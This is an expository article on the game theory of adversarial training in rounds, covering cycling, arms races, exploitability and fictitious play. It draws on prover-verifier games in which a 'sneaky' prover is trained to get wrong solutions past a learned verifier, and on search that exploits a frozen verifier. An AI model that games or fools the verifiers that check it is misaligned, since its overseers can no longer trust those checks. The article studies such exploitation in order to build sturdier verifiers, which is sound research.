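# Convergence and Cycling When Attackers and Defenders Are Trained Against Each Other in Turn

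## What game are a retrained attacker and defender playing?

Adversarial training in rounds is a way to make an AI system harder to fool. Developers train one model, the attacker, to find inputs on which a second model, the defender, fails. They retrain the defender on what the attacker found, train the attacker again against the updated defender, and repeat. A round is one full update of each model. Researchers have run such loops on Go programs, language models and learned verifiers, which are models that judge whether a solution is correct. The mathematics used to analyze these loops comes from game theory, and much of it is older than machine learning.

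An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows why developers retrain verifiers. A search procedure attacked a learned verifier of computer programs on 40 tasks. At each of 250 steps, it proposed 16 changes and kept the one the verifier scored highest. Against a frozen verifier, the search pushed the score as high as it would go within about 15 steps, while the true quality of the programs stuck at 0.178. When the experimenters corrected the verifier each round against true outcomes, quality reached 0.297 and was still climbing at the last step. The same search against a sound verifier reached 0.869, so the corrections closed about a sixth of the gap in quality between the frozen verifier and the sound one. The learned verifier remained a shallow model despite the corrections.

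### The loop, step by step

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully specified version of the loop. The verifier is a small language model, and the prover is a larger one that writes solutions to grade-school maths problems. The researchers know the right answer to every problem and split the problems into two halves so that the prover and verifier never train on the same one.

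In each round, the researchers first train the verifier, starting from its original weights, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The researchers then freeze the verifier and use reinforcement learning to train the prover, also from its original weights. A prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. Training stops once the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones. The researchers then add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's data for the next round. Because both models restart from their original weights, information about earlier attacks carries over only through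 this data.

Other versions change the attacker's job. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) still alternates training and restarts from base models, but gives the faithful and sneaky roles to "translator" models, separate from the solver that works out the answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the attacker corrupts a correct step in a chain of reasoning, and the defender labels the step correct or incorrect.

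The sneaky role is enough for the basic theory. The attacker is the sneaky prover, and the verifier judges its wrong solutions together with a fixed set of correct ones. Without the correct solutions, a useless verifier that rejected everything would be optimal, because it would never accept a wrong solution.

### Payoffs, mixtures and equilibrium

The payoff matrix has one row for each version of the defender that training could produce and one column for each attack. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the defender's score when version $i$ meets attack $j$, for instance the share of solutions that the verifier judges correctly. The game is zero-sum if the attacker's score is $-A_{ij}$, so that whatever one side gains the other loses.

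A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, $p$ for the defender and $q$ for the attacker, and when both sides draw at random the defender's expected score is

$$p^\top A q = \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j .$$

Usage varies a little. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the distribution is over the outputs of one network, whereas a mixture over rows is a distribution over whole trained models.

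A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. For the defender it is a row with the largest entry in $Aq$, and for the attacker a column with the smallest entry in $A^\top p$. At least one best response is always a pure strategy, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. A single model from one training run can therefore, in principle, be a full best response to a mixture of opponents. Game theorists call a procedure that returns a best response a best-response oracle. Each half of a round in the training loop is such an oracle, usually an approximate one.

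At a Nash equilibrium neither side gains by changing alone. In the notation that Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) use in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, where the row player maximises and the column player minimises, the pair $(p^\star, q^\star)$ is an equilibrium if

$$\max_i (A q^\star)_i \;=\; (p^\star)^\top A q^\star \;=\; \min_j (A^\top p^\star)_j .$$

No row scores more against $q^\star$ than $p^\star$ does, and no column holds $p^\star$ to a lower score than $q^\star$ does.

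John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a pair. His minimax theorem can also be put as an equation:

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^\top A q \;=\; V .$$

On the left, the defender commits to a mixture first and the attacker replies to it; in the middle, the attacker commits first. Both expressions equal $V$, the value of the game, so a side loses nothing by announcing its probabilities, provided that the actual draw stays hidden. A deployed verifier commits first, as on the left, since outsiders can query it as long as they like and train against it. The best outcome for a side that must commit first, knowing that the other will best-respond, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a finite zero-sum game with mixing allowed, it gives the defender the same $V$.

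Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. It is the total gain available to the two sides if each switched to a best response:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (A^\top p)_j .$$

Theorists often call it the duality gap. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) adds and subtracts the current score $p^\top A q$ to split the gap into the defender's possible gain, $\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q$, and the attacker's possible gain, $p^\top A q - \min_j (A^\top p)_j$. Neither gain can be negative, so if the total is at most $\epsilon$, neither side can improve by more than $\epsilon$, and a total of zero means equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) writes the same quantity as the sum of the two best-response payoffs, while *Preference-CFR* (2024) averages the two gains, which halves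 every figure.

The formula takes the minimum over every possible attack, which nobody can compute for attacks that a neural network might learn. Developers instead train an attacker and treat it as the best response. A better attacker may exist, so the exploitability they measure is a lower bound on the true exploitability.

### Three exploits and one patch

Suppose a verifier has three known weaknesses and training can repair only one at a time. The attacker picks one weakness to exploit. The defender scores 1 if it has patched that weakness and 0 otherwise.

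| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the patch matches the exploit, the attacker gains by switching to another exploit, and if it doesn't, the defender gains by switching to the matching patch. In both cases the exploitability is 1, the largest it can be in this game.

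The matrix is the 3-by-3 identity matrix, so $Aq = q$ and $A^\top p = p$, and the exploitability of any pair reduces to

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i q_i - \min_j p_j .$$

If three probabilities sum to 1, the largest is at least 1/3 and the smallest is at most 1/3, with equality only when all three are the same. The gap is therefore zero exactly when both sides play each option with probability 1/3, which is the only equilibrium. The defender's value is $V = 1/3$, and at equilibrium it gets that score whichever exploit the attacker chooses.

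In a lopsided pair, the defender patches with probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and the attacker uses the exploits with probabilities $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The defender's expected score is $0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.40$, which is above the value of the game. The defender could raise it to 0.5 by always patching exploit 1, a gain of 0.1. The attacker could lower it to 0.2 by always using exploit 2 or exploit 3, a gain of 0.2. The exploitability is the sum of these gains, 0.3. The score of 0.40 depends on the attacker playing badly. A competent attacker would hold the defender to 0.2, so a developer who reported 0.40 as the verifier's reliability would overstate it by a factor of two.

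In this game, a side that cannot randomize does worse by committing first. A defender who must announce a single patch scores 0, while one who sees the attacker's single choice in advance scores 1. If the side that commits first can randomize, the defender scores 1/3 in either case.

Suppose the defender gains a fourth row, a version that patches all three exploits and scores 1 against each. The defender can now guarantee 1 with a pure strategy, so the value of the game rises from 1/3 to 1. The old uniform pair is no longer an equilibrium, since its exploitability in the larger game is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. A developer whose training runs had never produced the fourth version would compute an exploitability of zero from the three saved rows. Double oracle and other methods that solve a game over saved models have the same problem.

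Whether a defender needs to randomise thus depends on what it can represent. For image classification, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) modelled attack and defence as a zero-sum game, proved that it has no pure equilibrium, and concluded that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of the data sit at 0 on a line and are labelled −1. The other half are labelled +1 and split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by a distance of up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, the other only to the right of +1/2, and the attacker can make either of them wrong on every point. Choosing between the two by coin flip lowers the worst-case error from 1 to 3/4, because a point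 that starts at 0 can move left or right but cannot fool both classifiers, so half of those attacks fail.

However, a third classifier has a lower worst-case error than a coin flip between the other two. It answers +1 only where both of them do, which is nowhere, so it is wrong on the half of the data with label +1 and right on the rest. Its worst-case error is 1/2, with no randomness. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved a general result for two classes. Thresholding any randomised classifier's probability of answering +1 gives deterministic classifiers, at least one of which has a worst-case error lower than the original's or as close to it as one likes. Randomising among a given set of classifiers helps only if the set lacks the classifiers produced this way.

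A verifier that accepts or rejects is a two-class classifier, and the fourth row of the example is a combination of this sort. It rejects anything that any of the three patched versions rejects, which works as long as the patches do not also reject correct solutions. The general result does not hold with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error.

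Treating the game as finite and zero-sum is a simplification on both counts. Neural networks have a continuum of possible weights, and some games with infinitely many strategies have no value, though Meunier and colleagues proved that the classifier game has approximate mixed equilibria under mild conditions on the loss. A prover that also argues for correct answers shares the verifier's interest in those cases, so the game is no longer zero-sum and can have useless equilibria. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

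### Convergence, cycling and arms races

If the loop converges over many rounds, exploitability falls towards zero, and no attack in the game can then push the defender's score much below $V$. Developers want this guarantee before relying on a verifier, because it covers attacks that nobody has trained yet. The guarantee is weak if $V$ is low, though. In the three-patch game, a defender that has converged still fails against two attacks in three.

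The loop may instead cycle, with both sides returning to strategies that the opponent had already beaten. Old exploits work again because later training undid the patch. Cycling is easy to miss from the round-by-round results because the defender does well each time against the attacker it has just trained on. In the three-patch game, a loop that holds one patch and one exploit at a time stays at exploitability 1 for as long as it runs.

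In an arms race, each new version beats all earlier opponents and then loses to the next one. The example becomes an arms race if the defender keeps its old patches, so that it holds patch 1, then patches 1 and 2, then all three. Exploit 2 beats the first of these defenders, and exploit 3 beats the first two. The race ends when the exploits run out, here after three patches. Nobody knows how many exploits a large neural network has. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a superhuman Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but still lost many games to newly trained ones.

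Replaying saved attackers against the current verifier will expose cycling but not an arms race, because in an arms race the verifier passes every such test. A developer can tell an arms race from convergence only by training a fresh attacker against the finished verifier and recording how much computation the attacker needs to win. A fresh attacker's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since an attacker with more computation or a different starting point might have found an exploit.

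## Why can training against the latest opponent go in circles?

In the simplest schedule, each side trains only against the opponent's current version. This schedule never settles in the three-patch game. Suppose the defender starts with patch 1, and the attacker chooses between equally effective exploits by taking the next one in numerical order, returning to 1 after 3.

| Round | Attacker switches to | Defender's score | Defender switches to | Defender's score |
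|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit 2 | 0 | Patch 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Exploit 3 | 0 | Patch 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Exploit 1 | 0 | Patch 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Exploit 2 | 0 | Patch 2 | 1 |

After round 3 the defender holds patch 1 again, so round 4 repeats round 1. A different tie-breaking rule could change which strategies appear in the cycle but would not end it, because no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. For example, an attacker that breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered exploit would alternate between exploits 2 and 1 and never use exploit 3.

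In any finite game where each version has a single best reply, the sequence of best replies eventually returns to an earlier version and repeats from then on. It stops changing only if it reaches a pure equilibrium. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, show how rare pure equilibria are when payoffs are random. With $n$ strategies on each side, the expected number in a zero-sum game is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$. This is also the probability that one exists, because a zero-sum game without ties has at most one. The probability is 30% for $n=3$ and about 1 in 9,200 for $n=10$. The length of the longest loop grows roughly as the square root of $n$. Real payoffs are more regular than random ones, since a verifier that catches one false solution tends to catch similar ones.

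### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Winning is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play, in which a program trains against its latest copy, relies on transitivity. It works if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

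They proved that every symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players choose from the same strategies, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the advantage of player $v$ over player $w$, for instance $v$'s probability of winning minus one half. Let $f(v)$ be $v$'s average advantage over all opponents. Then

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + \psi(v,w).$$

The bracketed term is the transitive part, a difference between two ratings. The remainder $\psi$ is the cyclic part. It averages to zero for every player, so a player's gains in $\psi$ against some opponents equal its losses against others.

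Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. If a player's advantage is its win rate minus 0.5, the three advantages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging each player's results, with a zero for the match against itself, gives A a rating of about 0.067 and B and C ratings of about −0.033. Differences in rating account for 0.1 of A's advantage over B, none of B's advantage over C, and −0.1 of C's advantage over A. Subtracting these amounts leaves a cyclic advantage of 0.2 in each pairing. Although A is the best player on average, training against A alone would still produce C.

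However, a cyclic part does not prove that a loop exists. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, there is no loop, but the ratings are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and a cyclic advantage of 1/6 remains in each pairing. This happens because the split assumes that advantages add up, but win rates cannot rise past 100%. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of Elo* that the Elo ratings used in chess also fail to recover the transitive part of some simple transitive games.

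Balduzzi and colleagues leave out games in which the two sides have different roles, such as attack and defence. One way to include them is to have each competitor play both sides, so that a strategy is a defender paired with an attacker. In the three-patch game, every patch stops one of the three exploits, so all nine pairs have the same rating and the whole game is cyclic. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gives a related way to decompose games that doesn't require this pairing.

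*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) showed that competition becomes more transitive as A's performance against B becomes more correlated with its performance against C. For a verifier, this correlation is higher when patches against one attacker also work against the next. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) finds that competition among similar agents is highly transitive in expectation. A developer who fine-tunes a model slightly each round may therefore see a clear ranking among neighbouring versions, although versions many rounds apart could still form a loop.

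Most games have both parts, so a training run can circle and improve at once. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other in shared memory. Training against the full history of opponents, instead of only the previous champion, produced 77% fewer triplets in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Yet the programs trained against only the previous champion also improved over the rounds, defeating or tying a growing share of 317 human-written programs. These runs still drew on earlier rounds, because each round's search started from all the earlier champions.

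### Are games most cyclic at middling skill?

If cycling faded as players improved, a developer could get past it by continuing to train. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies at that skill level that beat one another in loops. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, widest in the middle, and narrow again near the best play.

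Their argument includes a proof that very long loops exist. If each player can send $n$ bits of information through its moves while either side can still win, one can build $2^n$ strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy starts by encoding its own number in its moves and reading its opponent's number. Both strategies then look up which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. In Go, players can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which gives a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are weak and contrived, so the proof is little help in predicting which loops will occur in training.

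The experiments are more directly relevant to training. For most games, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table and labeled the strategies it used the top layer. They then removed those strategies and repeated the procedure on the rest. In the real games, which included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, the middle layers were the largest.

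They then simulated learning with a population of fixed size, replacing the oldest member at each step with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. With a population of one, this is training against the latest opponent. Small populations cycled in all the real games, but above a critical size almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. In an artificial game with a single rating per player, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, no population size stopped the cycling.

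Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that all of these strategies came from AI programs, which may not play like people. They analysed over a billion human chess games and found the same shape, with non-transitivity peaking where most players' ratings lie. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar bulge at middle skill levels in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The StarCraft II evidence is weaker because it came from the training run of the program AlphaStar, whose later agents had trained to beat the earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the shape.

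In some games, the layers do not narrow at the highest skill levels. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the layers keep growing with skill because a strong player must mix over every ordering of the fields. Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with hidden cards, looked similar. A verifier with many interchangeable weaknesses resembles Blotto more than chess. In the three-patch game, optimal play uses every patch equally, so a defender remains in the cyclic region even as it becomes more skilled. The spinning-top result therefore gives little reason to expect an attack-and-defence loop to stop circling by itself.

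### A classifier that reverses itself every round

The three-patch game unsurprisingly doesn't settle, because it has no pure equilibrium. But *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that training against the latest opponent can fail to settle even when a pure equilibrium exists and the equilibrium defender is unique and robust.

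Their data have a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and features $x_i$ that are independent of one another given the label. Feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so its sign carries some information about the label. The attacker may shift each feature of each example by at most $\varepsilon$. A feature is robust if $|\mu_i| > \varepsilon$, and non-robust otherwise, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average signal. The defender is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. It chooses the weights $w$ to minimise

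$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's shift. The first term penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right, and the second penalises large weights. The attacker maximises the same quantity.

An attacker that knows the classifier's weights does best by pushing every feature as far as it can towards the wrong answer, with $\delta = -y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Suppose a non-robust feature has mean $\mu = 0.01$ on examples labelled +1, and the attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the feature's current weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02 and the mean becomes −0.01. The feature now points the other way, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original data, the mean becomes 0.03, and the next classifier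 can return to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next.

A weight that crosses or reaches zero moves by at least its own size, so

$$\lVert w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2 .$$

The classifier can converge only if its weights on non-robust features shrink to zero. The theorem gives a family of data distributions where they do not. One robust feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Many weaker, non-robust features have positive means below $\varepsilon/2$ and bounded variance. If there are enough of these weaker features and $\lambda$ is large enough, the classifier keeps a substantial share of its weight on them in every round, so it never converges.

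At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the robust features by the full $\varepsilon$ but shifts each non-robust feature only far enough to make its mean zero. The non-robust features then carry no average signal, so the defender's best response is to give them zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. The alternating loop doesn't reach it because the attacker always shifts the non-robust features too far, which turns them into useful signals of the opposite sign. Even a defender that started at the equilibrium could move away from it, because the attacker's formula doesn't shift features with zero weight. The next classifier would then be trained on those features' original signals and could start using them again.

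A defender that anticipates the attack avoids the problem. In what they call optimal adversarial training, Balcan and colleagues substituted the attacker's formula into the defender's objective and minimised the result. The defender commits first and plans for the attacker's best response, as in a Stackelberg game. Each unit of weight on feature $i$ adds at most $|\mu_i|$ to the average margin of a correct prediction, while the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$, so a non-robust feature is never worth using.

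They compared the two procedures on synthetic data with 2,000 features, using the values of $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ above and a robust feature that predicted the correct label 70% of the time. Alternating training gave a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training gave 70% on both, the most the robust feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the anticipating classifier reached about 80% accuracy under attack by step 10, compared with 20% for the one trained by alternating.

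The alternating loop worked better when the defender trained less in each round. With one gradient step per round on the digit images, its accuracy under attack was close to that of optimal adversarial training. Compared with one step, two steps lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points and three lowered it by almost 20. More steps bring the defender closer to an exact best response, and so closer to the reversals in the theorem. Small alternating steps have different convergence problems from full best responses.

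The proof relies on a linear model, independent features and exact best responses. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) extends the explanation to robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on new data falls late in training. It attributes the fall to the network memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops, much as the linear classifier wrongly learns from shifted features.

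Xu, Li and colleagues, in *AT-Field* (2026), dispute the theorem's scope because deep classifiers use features that depend on one another. They argue that the conflict is instead between training examples. Two examples that the network represents similarly but that have different labels push its weights in opposite directions, and if they fall in different batches, each update can undo the last. Attacks make such pairs more common by moving examples towards the wrong class. Xu and colleagues therefore train on each attacked example together with the most similar clean one. On the CIFAR-10 image set, this raised the accuracy of the method they built on from 82.25% to 83.07% on clean images, and from 48.33% to 48.58% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their argument, which uses a local linear approximation, shows that updates can conflict but not that a deep network returns to old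 weights. The small gains also suggest that this conflict was not the main limit on robustness.

### Reading a cross-play table

Researchers can check for cycling by testing every saved defender against every saved attacker. In the two invented tables below, attacker A2 trained against defender D1, defender D2 then trained against A2, and so on. Each entry is the percentage of trials that the defender wins.

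A cycling run:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 10 | 15 | 88 | 12 |
| D2 | 14 | 91 | 9 | 16 | 90 |
| D3 | 12 | 15 | 92 | 10 | 13 |
| D4 | 89 | 11 | 14 | 93 | 8 |

An arms race:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| D2 | 88 | 91 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| D3 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 10 | 12 |
| D4 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 93 | 8 |

During training, a developer sees each defender's win rate against the attacker it has just trained on, and then against the next attacker. In both tables, the win rate against the latest attacker rises from 90% to 93%, and the next attacker cuts it to 10%, 9%, 10% and 8%. Because the training loop produces the same numbers in both runs, a developer cannot use a rising win rate against the latest opponent to tell cycling from an arms race.

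The arms race and the cycling run differ below the diagonal, where later defenders meet earlier attackers. In the arms race these entries stay near 90%, as expected if the defender keeps its old patches. In the cycling run most of them are low, so old exploits work again. The entries above the diagonal show whether the attacker is also returning to old exploits. D1 beats A4, which it never trained against, because A4 has gone back to the exploit that A1 used. If these entries were also low, the defender would still be forgetting, but the attacker would be finding new exploits instead of reusing old ones.

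The shortest loop involves two attackers and two defenders. Counting triplets, as Kumar and colleagues did, does not work here because defenders do not play defenders. In the cycling table, D1 beats A1, A1 beats D2, D2 beats A2, and A2 beats D1. A developer can find such loops by searching for two defenders that each beat an attacker the other loses to. The arms-race table contains no such pair, because each defender beats everything its predecessors beat. If win rates are noisy, the developer needs enough trials per cell to rule out accidental reversals. The Go defenders that Tseng and colleagues trained fit the arms-race pattern better than the cycling pattern.

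### What causes the loop, and when does it stop?

Old exploits can return because the defender lacks the capacity to resist them all. In the original three-patch game, no version of the defender has two patches, so gaining one means losing another. Old exploits can also return because the defender forgets, even if a version with all three patches exists. That version scores 1 against exploit 2, but so does a version with patch 2 alone. Training against exploit 2 therefore gives no extra reward for having all three patches, or for keeping patch 1 while learning patch 2.

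Training one defender on all the saved attacks helps separate these causes. If it stops them all, the earlier defenders had enough capacity but forgot earlier attacks. If it fails, the model may be too small, although poor data or too little training could produce the same result. Neither cause explains the behavior of Balcan and colleagues' classifier, which can represent the equilibrium, but whose best response to the latest attack moves it away from that equilibrium.

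Training against the latest opponent does settle in some games. If a single rating decides who wins, each victory over the current opponent is real progress, and self-play keeps improving. Training also settles in potential games, where one function tracks every player's gain from switching strategy, so each best response raises that function until no player can raise it further. A zero-sum game is an exact potential game only if its payoffs have the form $A_{ij} = r_i + c_j$. The same defender is then best against every attacker, so developers would rarely need several rounds to find it.

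Changing the order of updates does not help when there are only two sides. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that in large games, taking turns in a fixed order almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, while updating in a random order almost always does if one exists. With just an attacker and a defender, a random order only adds repeated updates, and a side that updates again against an unchanged opponent stays where it is.

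Shared interests do more to prevent cycling. Karelas and colleagues note that best responses always end at a pure equilibrium when both players have the same payoffs. They also cite a proof by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini that best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability in large random games where the players' payoffs coincide with some fixed probability above zero and are otherwise independent. A prover with both a helpful and a sneaky role fits this model only in part, because in the sneaky role the payoffs are opposed, not independent. Even if training settled, it would not guarantee a good verifier, since it could settle at the useless equilibrium that Anil and colleagues describe.

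## Does training against all past opponents converge, and how fast?

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker gains nothing by keeping its old patches. One remedy is to save every attacker and train the next defender against all of them with equal weight. The next attacker trains against all the saved defenders in the same way. Game theorists call this fictitious play. George W. Brown proposed it in 1949 as an algorithm for calculating the value of a game.

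Let $x_t$ count how often the defender has chosen each row in the first $t$ steps, and let $y_t$ count the attacker's choices of columns. The next choices are

$$i_t \in \arg\max_i (A y_t)_i , \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j ,$$

and each side adds one to the count of the strategy it chose. The entry $(Ay_t)_i$ is the total score that defender $i$ would have earned against every attacker so far, so the defender picks the version with the highest total. Dividing the counts by $t$ gives the averages $p_t = x_t/t$ and $q_t = y_t/t$, which are mixed strategies. In a training loop, drawing from $p_t$ means picking one of the $t$ saved defenders at random.

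In the three-patch game, these rules simplify because the payoff matrix is the identity. The defender patches the exploit that the attacker has used most, and the attacker uses the exploit that the defender has patched least. The table shows the first nine steps, with both sides starting at 1 and breaking ties in favour of the lowest number.

| Step | Patch | Exploit | Patch counts | Exploit counts | Exploitability of the averages |
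|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 3, 4, 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 3, 5, 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 3, 5, 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.44 |

In this game, training against the latest opponent leaves exploitability at 1 forever. Fictitious play reduces it, though unevenly. After nine steps, only one of the nine saved defenders has patch 3, so the defender's mixture would score only 1/9 against an attacker that always used exploit 3, while the equilibrium mixture guarantees 1/3.

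In the table, both sides choose at the same time. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns, so the second player could respond to the first player's newest choice. Brown's version is closer to the usual training loop, and the main convergence theorem covers both versions.

### The choices cycle while the averages converge

The long-run pattern is clearer in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Both players have the same options, so if they both start with rock and break ties in the same order, they make the same choice at every step.

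After the first rock, paper has the highest total. Each time the players choose paper, scissors gains a point and rock loses one. Scissors ties paper after the second paper and overtakes it after the third. The players then choose scissors five times before rock takes the lead, and rock seven times before paper does. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact counts for this pattern, in which each run is two steps longer than the one before.

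| Steps | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Length of latest run | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 11 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 59 | 0.044 |

The players never stop cycling. At step 900 they have just chosen scissors 59 times in a row and are about to choose rock 61 times. The averages converge because each run, although longer than the last, makes up a shrinking share of the history. The latest run is 56% of all choices at step 9 and under 7% at step 900. After $t = 9k^2$ steps the exploitability is $4/(9k)$, or $4/(3\sqrt{t})$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. This is the exploitability of a player who draws a model at random from the whole history, and the latest model alone is as exploitable as ever.

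### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the exploitability of the players' average strategies falls to zero in every finite zero-sum game, however the players break ties and whether they move together or in turn. The guarantee covers even attacks the attacker has never used.

The proof follows the accumulated gap,

$$G_t = \max_i (A y_t)_i - \min_j (A^\top x_t)_j ,$$

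which is $t$ times the exploitability of the averages. Robinson had to show that for any small $\varepsilon$, $G_t$ eventually stays below $\varepsilon t$. She argued by induction on the number of strategies. If each side has only one, the gap is always zero. For a larger game, assume that the theorem holds for every smaller game that results from deleting rows or columns. There is then some number of steps $w$ over which fictitious play in any of these smaller games accumulates a gap of less than $\varepsilon w/2$. Divide the history of the full game into windows of $w$ steps.

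In some windows, at least one strategy is never a best response. Play then proceeds exactly as it would in the smaller game without that strategy, so the gap grows by less than $\varepsilon w/2$. (Robinson's theorem allows the players to start from existing totals, so the smaller game can begin in the middle of a history.)

In the remaining windows, every strategy is a best response at some moment. If every payoff has absolute value at most $a$, no total can move by more than $aw$ within a window. Each of a player's strategies had the best total at some point, so all that player's totals end within $2aw$ of one another. Robinson showed that the accumulated gap is then at most $4aw$, however long the game has already run. Each window after the last of this kind adds less than $\varepsilon w/2$ to the gap. So $G_t$ is at most about $4aw + \varepsilon t/2$, which is no more than $\varepsilon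 t$ once $t$ reaches $8aw/\varepsilon$.

The argument also gives a rate. Each time the induction adds a strategy, it multiplies the number of steps needed by something proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Shrinking a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns to a single cell takes $m+n-2$ deletions, so the exploitability after $t$ steps is at most of order

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)} .$$

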